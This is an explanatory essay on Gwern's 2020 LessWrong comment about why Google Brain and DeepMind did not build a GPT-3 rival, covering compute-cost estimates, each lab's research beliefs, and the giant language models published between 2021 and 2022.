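# Gwern's 2020 comment on why Google Brain and DeepMind did not scale up language models

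## July 2020: the post, the question and Gwern's answer

In July 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen posted a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, to explain why Google had nothing to match GPT-3. OpenAI had published GPT-3 two months earlier. It was a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Google looked better placed to build one. It had far more money and hardware, Google Brain and DeepMind were two of the world's leading AI laboratories, and its researchers had invented the Transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses. Gwern argued that the two laboratories lacked only OpenAI's conviction that a simple network would gain new abilities if someone made it large enough.

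Gwern is a pseudonymous researcher who publishes long essays on a personal website. The introduction to a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Anonymous Writer Who Predicted AI Trajectory On $12K/year Salary*, credits Gwern as one of the first people to anticipate the scaling of language models. Gwern did not work at any of the three laboratories.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. It surprised users by picking up tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. It could do some arithmetic, translate, and unscramble anagrams this way, though nobody had designed it to learn from its prompt. The paper appeared on 28 May 2020 and received little praise. Two years later, Gwern recalled much scoffing at the waste of training a model so much larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks.

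Earlier that year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had measured how a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls as its compute, data and parameters grow. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) uses a formula for this relationship, called a scaling law: L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula predicts a loss of about 1.73, and its actual loss was in line with the prediction. A hundred times as much compute would multiply the loss by 100^(−0.048), or about 0.80, reducing it to about 1.39. The loss therefore falls slowly but steadily as compute grows.

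The scaling hypothesis goes well beyond that measurement. In Gwern's strong form of it, once researchers have a network design that keeps working as it grows, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because that is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its tasks and data. Gwern reasons that the last improvements in predicting text are the hard ones. A model can get a long way on spelling and grammar, but to predict reliably that ice cream in a freezer will "freeze" and not "melt", it needs some grasp of how the world works. Gwern admits that this argument had never seemed convincing on its own, because there might not be enough text in existence, or the model might use all its capacity on surface detail. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind, although the law predicts only the loss, and Gwern knew of nobody who could say which abilities the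 next reduction would bring.

### Jones's arithmetic

The comment was a reply under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post that Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, published on LessWrong on 27 July 2020. Jones defined an overhang as a period in which people already have the means to build transformative AI but have not built it because nobody has realised that it is possible. When somebody does realise, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones worried that the world was in such a period.

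Jones's case was mostly financial. Jones used an estimate of $5m for the compute that trained GPT-3 and guessed that labour cost another $10m. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20bn a year on research and development and another $20bn on capital investment, which Jones rounded to $100bn for the three together. GPT-3's compute cost 1/20,000 of that. Jones thought it "entirely plausible" that a company would spend $1bn or more on a model 100 times larger, if its executives stopped treating language processing as blue-sky research and started considering how many quarters it would take to make a profit.

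Jones also worked out the price of a petaflop/s-day of compute. An Nvidia V100, the data-centre chip behind the $5m estimate, cost about $10,000 and performed about 30 trillion operations a second. Supplying one petaflop/s takes 33 of them, so a petaflop/s-day costs roughly $1,000 if the buyer writes off the chips over a year. An RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, cost about $1,000 and could in principle reach 125 trillion operations a second on the arithmetic that neural networks use. Eight of these cards would supply one petaflop/s, which lowers the price of a petaflop/s-day to about $25.

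GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations. Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, and the rest is multiplication:

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | At $1,000 each | At $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,600 | $3.6m | $90,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 360,000 | $360m | $9m |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.6 million | $3.6bn | $90m |

The first figure is below $5m because Jones counted about 500 chip-years of work, while 3.14 × 10^23 operations at the stated speed need only about 330. Jones was also loose in the other direction, pricing a run 1,000 times larger at $1bn. These errors are small compared with the 40-fold difference between the two columns. The $25 price assumes cheap cards running at their theoretical peak, and Jones strongly suspected that other bottlenecks ruled this out, since otherwise GPT-3 "would've happened much sooner". Neither price includes salaries, electricity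 or failed experiments. But the argument still holds at the higher price, because a run 100 times the size of GPT-3 would have cost less than half a percent of what the three companies spent in a year.

Jones therefore predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

The timetable was the weaker half of the post, as Jones's own list of obstacles shows. Jones expected there to be enough text, because a library of 130 million books would hold more than the 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that a model 1,000 times larger might need. But Jones conceded that three other obstacles might take longer than months to fix. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the computation needed for longer passages rose with the square of their length. Engineers who could link 500 chips might need new algorithms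 to link 500,000. GPT-3's chips already amounted to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a single project 100 times larger would have taken a full quarter's supply.

Jones was also puzzled that the scaling law's discoverers expected it to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used, and suspected a misunderstanding. Gwern replied in the thread that the breakdown point was very uncertain and could lie anywhere from 10,000 to 1,000,000 petaflop/s-days, and that a model able to read longer passages would probably raise it.

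### The question about Google, and seven claims

One reader of the post asked what had stopped Google and DeepMind from training such large models in private. The companies "aren't stupid", the reader wrote, Google had invented the Transformer, and GPT-2 had already caused a public commotion a year earlier. The reader added that a company close to general intelligence would have good commercial and safety reasons to keep quiet about it. Or perhaps there was a technical obstacle, and engineers might have to train a model of 100 billion parameters before they could learn to train one of a trillion.

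Gwern's reply to that question rejects the idea of a secret model, says little about the technical obstacle, and offers a third explanation. It makes seven claims that later events could support or contradict. In order, they are:

1. **Neither laboratory has a secret equivalent of GPT-3.** "They do not have any such thing", Gwern writes, because Google Brain and DeepMind do not believe in the scaling hypothesis as Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI do. Gwern prefaces this with "as far as I can tell" and offers no direct evidence about unpublished work. It is an inference from what the laboratories seemed to believe.

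2. **Google Brain is too practical and short-term to make the bet.** Gwern allows that the group around the researcher Quoc Le "occasionally surprises you". The main example is GShard, a translation model of 600 billion parameters that Google had just described. GShard is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters on each input, so its size overstates the compute behind it. In Gwern's reading Google Brain built it mostly because it expected to put something like it into Google Translate.

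3. **DeepMind expects to rebuild the brain module by module, over another decade or two, and will not bet the company.** Gwern ascribes this view to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and is unsure about Shane Legg, another founder. The modules may be large and expensive, but researchers must still invent and tune each one. Gwern's example is Agent57, a DeepMind system for Atari games that combined a great many techniques. DeepMind would "pour on the gas" once a design had shown that it scaled, as it did with AlphaZero (board games) and AlphaStar (the video game StarCraft II). Otherwise it could afford patience, with Google's money behind it and a store of talent and private code that it took for a lasting advantage.

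4. **OpenAI is betting that simple algorithms on large simple networks will gain powerful abilities, and that these will attract the money for more scaling.** Gwern compares this to a startup that thinks it knows an important secret. OpenAI also had little to lose, since with a smaller staff and no patron like Google it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. If it was wrong to trust what Gwern calls "the God of Straight Lines On Graphs", it would have been a footnote anyway.

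5. **The cost is trivial, so what rivals lack is "the courage of their convictions".** Gwern compares the necessary budgets with large scientific projects and with AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google. A parenthesis warns the reader never to underestimate the "tweaking and special sauce" that copying takes.

6. **Rivals will not admit fault and try to overtake OpenAI until it is too late.** Gwern calls them "too hidebound and deeply philosophically wrong", and points to the criticism that greeted each OpenAI release, from the first GPT through a robot hand and a team of video-game agents to GPT-3. Faced with a choice between budgeting tens of millions of dollars for compute and writing a tweet about why GPT-3 proves scaling a dead end, most people "will get busy on the tweet".

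7. **The sign to watch is whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects" join in.** Gwern's list of usual suspects is Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, the Allen Institute, DeepMind and Google Brain, the volunteer group EleutherAI, and Facebook's AI laboratory.

Gwern later included an expanded version of the comment in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which clarifies the disagreement with DeepMind. Gwern says there that DeepMind holds a "weak scaling hypothesis", in which compute matters a great deal, but chiefly for finding the right algorithms, and each module can be scaled up once somebody has found it. An AI at the level of a rat would then only need scaling up to reach the level of a human. So both laboratories expected to use enormous amounts of compute, but they disagreed about whether the right algorithms had to be invented first.

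The figures available in July 2020 supported the fifth claim well. One of the Waymo funding rounds that Jones mentions was worth $2bn, 400 times the estimated cost of GPT-3's compute. Gwern adds in the essay that GPT-3 used only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind had finished years before. But this shows only that Google could afford the experiment. A company that declines to spend $5m on a project may not believe in it, may see no product in it, or may want its best engineers for other work, and outsiders can hardly tell these reasons apart. Gwern's second, third and fourth claims are about what people inside three organisations believed, so testing them requires testimony as well as publications.

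The sixth claim has a different weakness. Gwern never says when "too late" would be. DeepMind and Google Brain are on the list of usual suspects, so a giant model from either would count against the sixth claim but would not be the sign described in the seventh.

Gwern and Jones agreed about the cost but made nearly opposite forecasts from it. Jones expected executives to see the bargain within months, but withdrew that forecast the following year. Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

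### How readers received it

Some of the best objections came from the same thread. One reader doubted that Google had any use for GPT-3, arguing that it probably cost much more to run than whatever Gmail used to suggest text, that the extra accuracy might be worth little, and that somebody at Google able to approve $15m would have to believe in a large market. Gwern answered that GPT-3 could summarise web pages and advertisements for Google's existing search and advertising systems, and that at Google's scale even a modest improvement "ought to be worth billions". Another reader pointed out that Google Search already used BERT, Google's own much smaller language model. That fits Gwern's picture of Google Brain as practical, but it also suggests a less damning reason for stopping at BERT's size, that BERT was good enough for the job.

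Another commenter disputed Gwern's picture of Google Brain, pointing out that in 2019 the lab had needed only half a year to produce T5, a Transformer eight times larger than GPT-2, and had concluded that size was key to progress. The commenter would not have been surprised to see a trillion-parameter model from Google by the end of 2020. The T5 work is the strongest evidence against Gwern in the thread because Google Brain had actually built and published it.

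A third reader asked whether there was at least a 30% chance that Google was right for the next five years, and that more compute would improve the models without making them worth their price. Jones thought the chance was at least that high but that it did not matter, because refusing to risk a billion dollars on a 70% chance of a "trillion-dollar technology" would be absurd. Here Jones assumed that the first company to market would keep most of the gain. Jones had been less sure of that in the original post, which listed competition among many similar models as one of the things that might hold back investment.

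Jones agreed with Gwern about the laboratories. Jones wrote that the comment brought to mind failed theories in physics, and how long one person "with a major prior success to their name" can keep promoting a theory as the evidence against it grows.

The discussion soon spread to other sites. The technology site Slashdot ran Jones's opening paragraphs on 28 July, drawing 85 comments, and Hacker News also had a thread. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen separately shared Gwern's comment on Twitter, and his tweet had 126 likes when a LessWrong reader reported it. These numbers are small, but many of the readers worked on AI or AI safety.

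Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then chose the post for the site's curated list, which sends it to a wider set of subscribers. He singled out Gwern's comment as a useful starting point for understanding the field, but added that nobody should take it for "a complete map". He had also considered whether promoting the idea of an overhang would encourage companies to scale up with no concern for safety, and had decided that it added little risk. When Jones asked why, Habryka answered that many people in machine learning already held the view, that stating it clearly could help people coordinate, and that after Hacker News "the cat is out of the bag".

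One reader was less comfortable with Gwern's comment, seeing it as in effect "a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with" OpenAI, which the reader thought cared more about the common good than a typical AI group did. Jones doubted that the comment could make much difference (*All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong). Any technology executive could wonder unprompted why a competitor had an ability that their own company lacked, and Jones would have been very surprised if the leaders of Google Brain and DeepMind were not already fighting about it. Jones thought the bigger question was why OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers that summer, which let everyone see the evidence.

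Someone else answered that having the thought is the easy part. Carmakers could have told themselves at any time in the previous 15 years that the future was electric, but most had been slow to switch. In the essay, Gwern makes the same point by adapting St Augustine's prayer: "grant me scale & compute—but not yet".

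## Before the comment: what the three labs believed and spent

While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, David Luan, its vice-president of engineering, expected Google to build such a model first. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, he said he woke up stressed every day because Google had the compute and the people who had invented the underlying technology. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had already given a talk about wanting a model with a trillion parameters. Luan thought OpenAI was probably duplicating Shazeer's work, and just wanted to finish GPT-3 before the rival model appeared.

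No rival appeared. Luan later moved to Google, where he led the language-model work for a year and helped run Google Brain, and learned that its researchers "just couldn't get critical mass". He would have inherited any secret model, so his testimony is the best support for Gwern's first claim, that neither lab had an equivalent of GPT-3. The evidence about DeepMind is less direct. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, regarded language models as a dead end until he saw GPT-3, and DeepMind's own giant model, Gopher, came later.

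Gwern's explanation for the missing model is harder to check than the fact that it was missing. By July 2020, Google Brain had described three language systems relevant to his explanation.

### What Google Brain had built

T5, from October 2019, treats every language task as turning one text into another, so a single design can translate, summarise or answer questions. Its largest version has 11 billion parameters. OpenAI estimated in the GPT-3 paper that training it took 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used for GPT-3. One of Gwern's critics had cited T5 as proof that Google Brain understood the importance of size. Its builders, Colin Raffel and colleagues, did understand this. They called it unsurprising that larger models did better, and thought cheaper hardware might keep making scale worthwhile. They also pointed out that many people need a smaller model, and asked for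 research into getting strong performance with less compute.

Meena, a chatbot from January 2020, is the more awkward case for Gwern. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) list the systems they found that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Meena is the earliest language model on the list, a few months before GPT-3. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimates that Meena took about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 30 days of training on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU AI chips. If the true figure is between 10^23 and that estimate, Meena took between a third and somewhat over half of GPT-3's compute, and the same cluster could have supplied all of GPT-3's compute in two to three months.

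Yet Meena has only 2.6 billion parameters, 67 times fewer than GPT-3. Google Brain spent the compute on training a small network on the same conversations many times. It had therefore already given a language model roughly the order of compute that a much larger network would need, but had not used it to find out what such a network could do. Cost does not easily explain this choice, but the choice would make sense if nobody in charge of the project expected size to bring new abilities.

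GShard, the 600-billion-parameter translation model that Gwern mentioned, used far less computation per token than its size suggests. Training a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every input, takes about six operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion comes to 3.15 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly the reported figure. GShard is instead a mixture of experts. Some of its layers contain 2,048 parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to at most two of them. Adding experts therefore gives the model more room to store what it learns but hardly changes the amount of calculation per token.

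Google's team trained GShard in 22 TPU core-years, whereas the dense translation model they compared it with took 235.5, although it had only 2.3 billion parameters. The same LessWrong commenter converts these figures to about 2.4 × 10^21 and 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. By that estimate, GPT-3 took about 130 times as much compute as GShard, despite having less than a third of its parameters. ST-MoE, a later Google model, also used little compute for its size, though the difference is smaller. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs, lists it as having 269 billion parameters but using only as much compute as a dense model with 32 billion.

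GShard translated better than the dense model it was compared with, using a tenth of the compute. This was a practical advance, as Gwern's second claim would predict, but it did not test whether a general model gains new abilities when someone spends a hundred times more on it. In 2022, Gwern still thought that mixtures of experts had been "a distraction" for Google Brain (*Are we in an AI overhang?*).

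### Disbelief, or a market for chips

Luan blames the way Google Brain allocated its hardware, not disbelief in scaling. Under what he calls the Brain Credit Marketplace, researchers used credits to buy chips at prices that moved with supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job "had to convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work". Luan thinks a research leader should move resources to the ideas that are working and close down others, and that nobody at Google was doing this. If its managers had given Shazeer half of their TPUs, he said, "I think they would have destroyed us."

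Luan has reasons to like this story, which credits OpenAI's victory to the focus he had helped to organise. By 2024 he was running a startup that depended on the same advantage. He also saw the marketplace from inside only after GPT-3. But Jeff Dean, who had built up Google Brain and had least to gain from agreeing, said in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* (February 2026) that he would "somewhat agree". Dean recalled writing a one-page memo that called it stupid to split Google's compute and best people among separate projects. The projects he named include DeepMind's Chinchilla and Flamingo, which date from 2022, so the memo shows that the problem lasted but is weak evidence of how bad it was in 2020.

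Dean's views also count against Gwern's account of what people believed. He wrote an undergraduate thesis on training neural networks in parallel in 1990, and says that when he returned to them at Google in 2011 he already felt that "we should scale up the size of neural networks". Shazeer wanted a trillion parameters. Both men had the conviction that Gwern found missing, and Gwern acknowledged Dean's "history & enthusiasm" in a 2022 update.

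Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, places the failure higher up in the company. At a Stanford event in December 2025 (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025), he said that Google "for sure messed up". By his account, Google had published the Transformer paper eight years earlier but had not taken it "all that seriously" and had not necessarily invested in scaling the compute. He also said the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Meena fits this account, since Google described it in a paper but did not let the public use it. Brin said that OpenAI "ran with it" and that some of the people who did so, such as Ilya Sutskever, had come from Google.

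These explanations overlap, because how researchers spend their credits in a chip market depends partly on what they believe. If most of Google Brain had expected a model 100 times larger to be the most important result in the field, 20 of them could have pooled their credits, and the Meena team evidently got a large cluster for a month. Some of those who kept their chips must have doubted scaling, and others must have wanted to finish their own papers. Management could have overruled all of them, but Brin's admission suggests that it did not care enough to try.

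The second claim is right about how Google Brain behaved as an organisation but wrong about several of its most important people. "Too practical" is also an odd description of the lab Luan joined, where work normally meant "you and your three best friends" writing a paper. A lab that works this way may never run one very expensive experiment, even if it is full of adventurous people.

### DeepMind and the doubt about language

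Gwern's third claim was that DeepMind expected to rebuild the brain module by module. A 2017 paper by Hassabis and three colleagues, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, gives this claim some support. It argues that a better understanding of the brain could be vital to building intelligent machines. It describes the brain as modular, with separate but interacting systems for functions such as memory, language and control, and contrasts this with a uniform network that learns by a single principle. It also lists abilities that AI still lacked, including an intuitive grasp of physics, planning by imagination and learning from a few examples, and draws ideas about each from neuroscience.

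Gwern exaggerates the position of Hassabis and his colleagues. They wanted to take inspiration from the brain's algorithms, but said that engineers need not copy biology slavishly, because what matters is what works. GPT-3 later weakened the case for their approach by learning from a few examples, an ability on their list, without any module designed for it.

Agent57, which DeepMind described in March 2020, shows how the approach worked in practice. It was the first system to beat a standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a well-known benchmark. Earlier agents had failed on a few games where rewards are rare or arrive long after the action that earned them. DeepMind's researchers diagnosed the weaknesses behind these failures and added a part to address each one. They gave the agent a short-term memory, a reward for reaching situations unlike those already recorded in the current game,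 a slower measure of novelty across many games, and a controller that learned when to explore and how far ahead to look. Gwern's picture of researchers inventing and tuning each piece by hand is accurate here.

The best evidence on what Hassabis thought about language comes from Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography for which Sebastian Mallaby interviewed him for more than 30 hours. The published excerpt, UX Magazine's *The Infinity Machine*, reports that Hassabis's founding business plan for DeepMind had dismissed as "mistaken yet highly influential" the idea that "language is intelligence expressed". Hassabis gave Mallaby two reasons for having doubted language models:

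- **Grounding.** A system that has read all of Wikipedia has learned how words relate to other words, but Hassabis did not see how it could connect them to the world. He doubted that it would know a dropped glass smashes, or what it feels like to pick one up. He thought a machine would have to act, either in a robot body or in a simulation.

- **The variety of human life.** Hassabis would have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour takes something like 10^50 bits of information, far more than anyone has written down. The internet has about 14 trillion words, roughly 10^13, and to his surprise that seems to be enough to cover most of it.

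Neither reason is an objection to scale. Hassabis could have believed that larger networks keep improving and still thought text was the wrong data to train them on. Gwern had already dropped a similar worry about text because of GPT-3. Mallaby says in a podcast, UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, that Hassabis also reversed his position when GPT-3 came out in 2020, because he could no longer explain its answers as regurgitation. So by late July, Gwern may have been describing a view that Hassabis was already abandoning.

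Mallaby also writes that in about 2017, instead of working with text, DeepMind researchers built Gaia, a simulated natural landscape, and told software agents to do things like pick apples. The agents learned by trial and error, so they could improve only after succeeding by chance. In such a complicated world, they might make ten million attempts without a success. Mallaby's explanation is that "the compute wasn't there yet". Gwern, by contrast, thought DeepMind was counting on steady progress with "little risk or surprise".

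Mallaby also writes that Hassabis and others at DeepMind looked down on OpenAI's work as mere engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence", in a passage that a LessWrong *Book review* quotes. The passage follows a remark about how much Sutskever loved OpenAI's respect for engineers, and Sutskever was one of Mallaby's sources, so the wording may partly reflect a rival's view. Still, it matches the attitude Gwern had inferred from outside.

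Gwern was also right that Hassabis would not stake DeepMind on one idea. The notes to Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*, an interview with Mallaby, describe Hassabis as hedging across every promising direction. That hardly fits a 20-year plan to assemble a brain, and DeepMind had more doubt about its own route than the third claim suggests.

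### What OpenAI believed before GPT-3

According to Luan, AI research changed in 2017 and most labs failed to notice. He credits OpenAI's awareness largely to Sutskever, its chief scientist, who kept saying that data centres would one day cover the world. Luan says OpenAI focused on "giant swings and bets", which is close to Gwern's image of a company making a startup-like bet. He adds that OpenAI had conviction, but "it wasn't until we started seeing results" that the direction became clear.

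Luan confirms the other half of the fourth claim, that OpenAI had little to lose. Part of his job was to explain why anyone should join, and being a "smaller Google Brain" with a shorter commute from San Francisco was not enough of a reason. His answer was to pick a few large scientific goals and pursue them whether or not the methods were new. The GPT-2 paper, which he helped write, described the model in about a paragraph because it was an ordinary Transformer. Luan and his colleague Alec Radford expected the field's veterans to hate the paper for its lack of novelty.

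OpenAI's results had also begun to attract money for more scaling. Luan demonstrated GPT-2 to Microsoft's leaders at the last meeting before the company invested $1bn in OpenAI. That was 200 times the estimated cost of GPT-3's compute.

By January 2020 OpenAI had measurements to support its belief in scaling. In the scaling-law paper, Kaplan and his nine co-authors found that loss fell smoothly, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, and that the network's depth and width mattered little within a wide range. They calculated that with ten times the compute, they should make the network about five times larger and less than double the data. This was nearly the opposite of what the Meena team had done. All ten also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

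OpenAI published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" four months before GPT-3 came out, so anyone at Google could have seen its graphs of loss falling as models grew. The graphs could not show whether a lower loss would bring anything useful, so readers had to judge that for themselves.

### The bill for games

Gwern's fifth claim was that Google could easily afford such a model, as its spending on games showed. The available estimates of training compute allow a direct comparison:

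| System | Laboratory | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master | DeepMind | 2017 | over 1.0 × 10^23 | over 32% |
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 or more | 50% or more |
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | 2019 | 0.5–2.0 × 10^23 | 16–64% |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI | 2019 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 21% |
| Meena | Google Brain | 2020 | 1.0–1.8 × 10^23 | 32–57% |
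| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 100% |
| GShard | Google Brain | 2020 | 2.4 × 10^21 | under 1% |

The figure for OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2, comes from Epoch AI, the research group where Rahman and his co-authors work. The table uses OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which is about half of GPT-3's compute, but other estimates put AlphaGo Zero's compute above GPT-3's.

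The estimate for AlphaStar is the least certain. The LessWrong commenter multiplies 12 agents by 44 days by 32 TPU boards, assumes the boards ran at a third of their top speed, and gets 2.02 × 10^23. But Rahman and colleagues list no game-playing system above 10^23 after the two AlphaGo models. Each board carries four chips, so if DeepMind used 32 chips per agent rather than 32 boards, the same calculation gives about 5 × 10^22, which would explain the disagreement.

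Even on the lowest of these figures, the two AlphaGo systems and AlphaStar together took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Google had therefore used about as much compute on two games as OpenAI used on GPT-3, most of it three years earlier, when compute cost more. The fifth claim holds for Google as a whole, but less well for a researcher at Google Brain, who could not use DeepMind's chips and had to bargain for those of neighboring teams.

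DeepMind's choice of games also fits Gwern's description of when it would "pour on the gas". The builders of a Go program could see from its wins and losses that each increase in compute improved its play, but researchers could not be sure from a language model's loss that more compute was making the model better.

### What Google would have done with it

A reader in the thread had asked what Google would use GPT-3 for, given how much it would cost to run. This commercial objection deserves more weight than Gwern gave it. Jones's post estimated that GPT-3 could write about 500 pages for a dollar. Google now handles some 10 million searches a minute, so generating one page per search would cost $20,000 a minute, or about $10bn a year. Google had fewer searches in 2020, but the cost would still have been billions of dollars a year. Gwern's proposal, to summarise web pages and advertisements,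 was cheaper because Google could have processed each one once and stored the result.

Another reader argued that massive compute would also have improved the algorithms of 1997 without making them worth the money, and that rivals might catch up before Google earned its investment back. Jones replied that even a 30% chance of Google being right was no reason to hold back, and the arithmetic supports this. A company that spends $1bn on a 70% chance of success breaks even on average if success brings in $1.43bn. That is about 0.14% of the trillion dollars Jones imagined, so the investment would be profitable even if competitors took nearly all of that trillion.

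But the sum leaves out the risk Brin named, that a chatbot could say foolish or offensive things and damage a company whose main business is giving people answers they trust. OpenAI had no such business to protect. This risk was a much stronger reason to keep a large model from the public than to avoid training one.

The first reader had also suggested that Google was sensibly looking for better network designs before scaling up existing ones. Someone replied that this made no sense if scaling alone might lead to something close to general intelligence. Brin regrets the underinvestment but still leans towards the first reader's view. He told his Stanford audience that better algorithms had contributed more over the past decade than extra compute, which he called "the dessert".

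## August 2020 to mid-2022: who followed GPT-3

By December 2020, less than five months after Gwern's comment, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, but it did not announce the model for another year. In the meantime, several companies that Gwern had not been watching published giant models of their own.

The table lists the main models by date of publication. LaMDA and Chinchilla have fewer parameters than GPT-3 but took a comparable amount of compute to train. Figures in the compute column are six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and a dash marks a figure that is missing or too uncertain to use.

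| Model | Organisation | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175bn | 300bn | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Switch Transformer | Google Brain | Jan 2021 | 1.6tn (mixture of experts) | – | – | – |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | Apr 2021 | 200bn | up to 317bn | up to 3.8 × 10^23 | up to 1.2 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204bn | – | – | – |
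| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | Aug 2021 | 178bn | 300bn | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | Oct 2021 | 530bn | 270bn | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2021 | 280bn | 300bn | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | Google | Jan 2022 | 137bn | 168–674bn | 1.4–5.5 × 10^23 | 0.4–1.8 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | Mar 2022 | 70bn | 1.4tn | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 540bn | 780bn | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |
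| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175bn | – | – | – |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Jul 2022 | 176bn | – | – | – |

Two of the token counts are uncertain. The survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 317 billion for PanGu-α, which may be the size of the dataset rather than the amount Huawei trained on. For LaMDA, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives 168 billion, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 674 billion. Google trained LaMDA on 1,024 TPU v3 chips for 57.7 days, according to *LaMDA* (2022). At their peak of 123 trillion operations a second each, those chips could have done 6.3 × 10^23 operations in that time. Training on 674 billion tokens would have required an implausible 88% of that, so LaMDA probably took about as much compute as GPT-3 or less.

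Switch Transformer has by far the most parameters but is the weakest evidence of a change of mind. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, begin by accepting that simple designs with a generous budget beat more complicated ones. But their model is a mixture of experts, like GShard, and sends each token to only one expert. Shazeer had reached a trillion parameters, but Google Brain had still not published a dense model of GPT-3's size.

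Gwern's seventh claim was that the sign to watch for was organisations other than the usual AI labs joining in. Huawei was the first to do so, within nine months, followed by Naver, a South Korean internet company, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup. The Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu also built giant models, and BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained *BLOOM* (2022) on a French public supercomputer.

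But the newcomers were mostly catching up with GPT-3. None of those in the table is known to have used much more compute than OpenAI had, and the two runs that went well beyond it, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, came from companies on Gwern's list. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found no trend in size among 27 models with more than 70 billion parameters, and very few models between 20 and 70 billion. One explanation they favour is that GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so researchers who wanted to beat it mostly tried even larger models. The sign Gwern was watching for had therefore appeared, but without the arms race Gwern had thought unlikely.

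### DeepMind's early start

Gwern's sixth claim, that rivals would not try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late, holds up less well. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours (38 days) in November and December 2020, on 4,096 TPU v3 chips in Google's data centre in Georgia. DeepMind had spent several months of 2020 collecting the text. It must therefore have committed to the project by the autumn, and may already have been preparing in the summer, when Gwern described it as patiently rebuilding the brain.

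With Gopher, DeepMind also did what Gwern had claimed rivals would not attempt. The model beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison. Google was not hiding a giant model when the reader asked about one in July 2020, but it was by that Christmas.

But DeepMind did not adopt OpenAI's philosophy. When it announced Gopher, the researcher Oriol Vinyals told Fortune that "we don't think that language or scale is the only way to go", and called the work part of a broader portfolio. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the vice-president of research, said that commercialising it was "not the focus right now". Gwern had treated admitting fault and trying to catch up as one step, but DeepMind tried to catch up without admitting much fault.

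Google Brain took longer. PaLM, its first dense model larger than GPT-3, came out 23 months after GPT-3. According to *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), training used 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 50 days and half as many for another 14. By then, someone at Google had evidently found a way around the internal chip market that David Luan blamed for the delay.

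### Cottier's study of the delays

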